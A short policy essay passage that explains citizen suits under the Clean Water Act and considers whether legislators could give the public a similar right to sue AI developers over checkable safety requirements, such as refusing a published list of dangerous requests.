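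The Clean Water Act lets outsiders sue over the pollution itself. A factory that discharges into a river needs a permit with numerical limits, and it must measure its own discharges and file regular public reports. If a report shows a discharge above the limit, a local group can sue after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently prosecuting the case. The court can order the factory to comply and to pay penalties to the Treasury. The factory's self-assessment is then the evidence against it, and a longer report wouldn't help its defense. The factory has an incentive to report a low figure, as the plants in Gujarat did, but knowingly filing a false report is a crime, and inspectors can take their own samples.

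Legislators could give the public a similar right over AI, but they would first have to set a limit or require particular safeguards. The right would work best for requirements that outsiders can check, such as that a released model refuse a published list of dangerous requests. Anyone could run that test and take the result to court. A limit on the yearly chance of disaster would be harder to litigate, because the developer holds most of the evidence and the two sides' experts' estimates could reasonably differ by a factor of ten.
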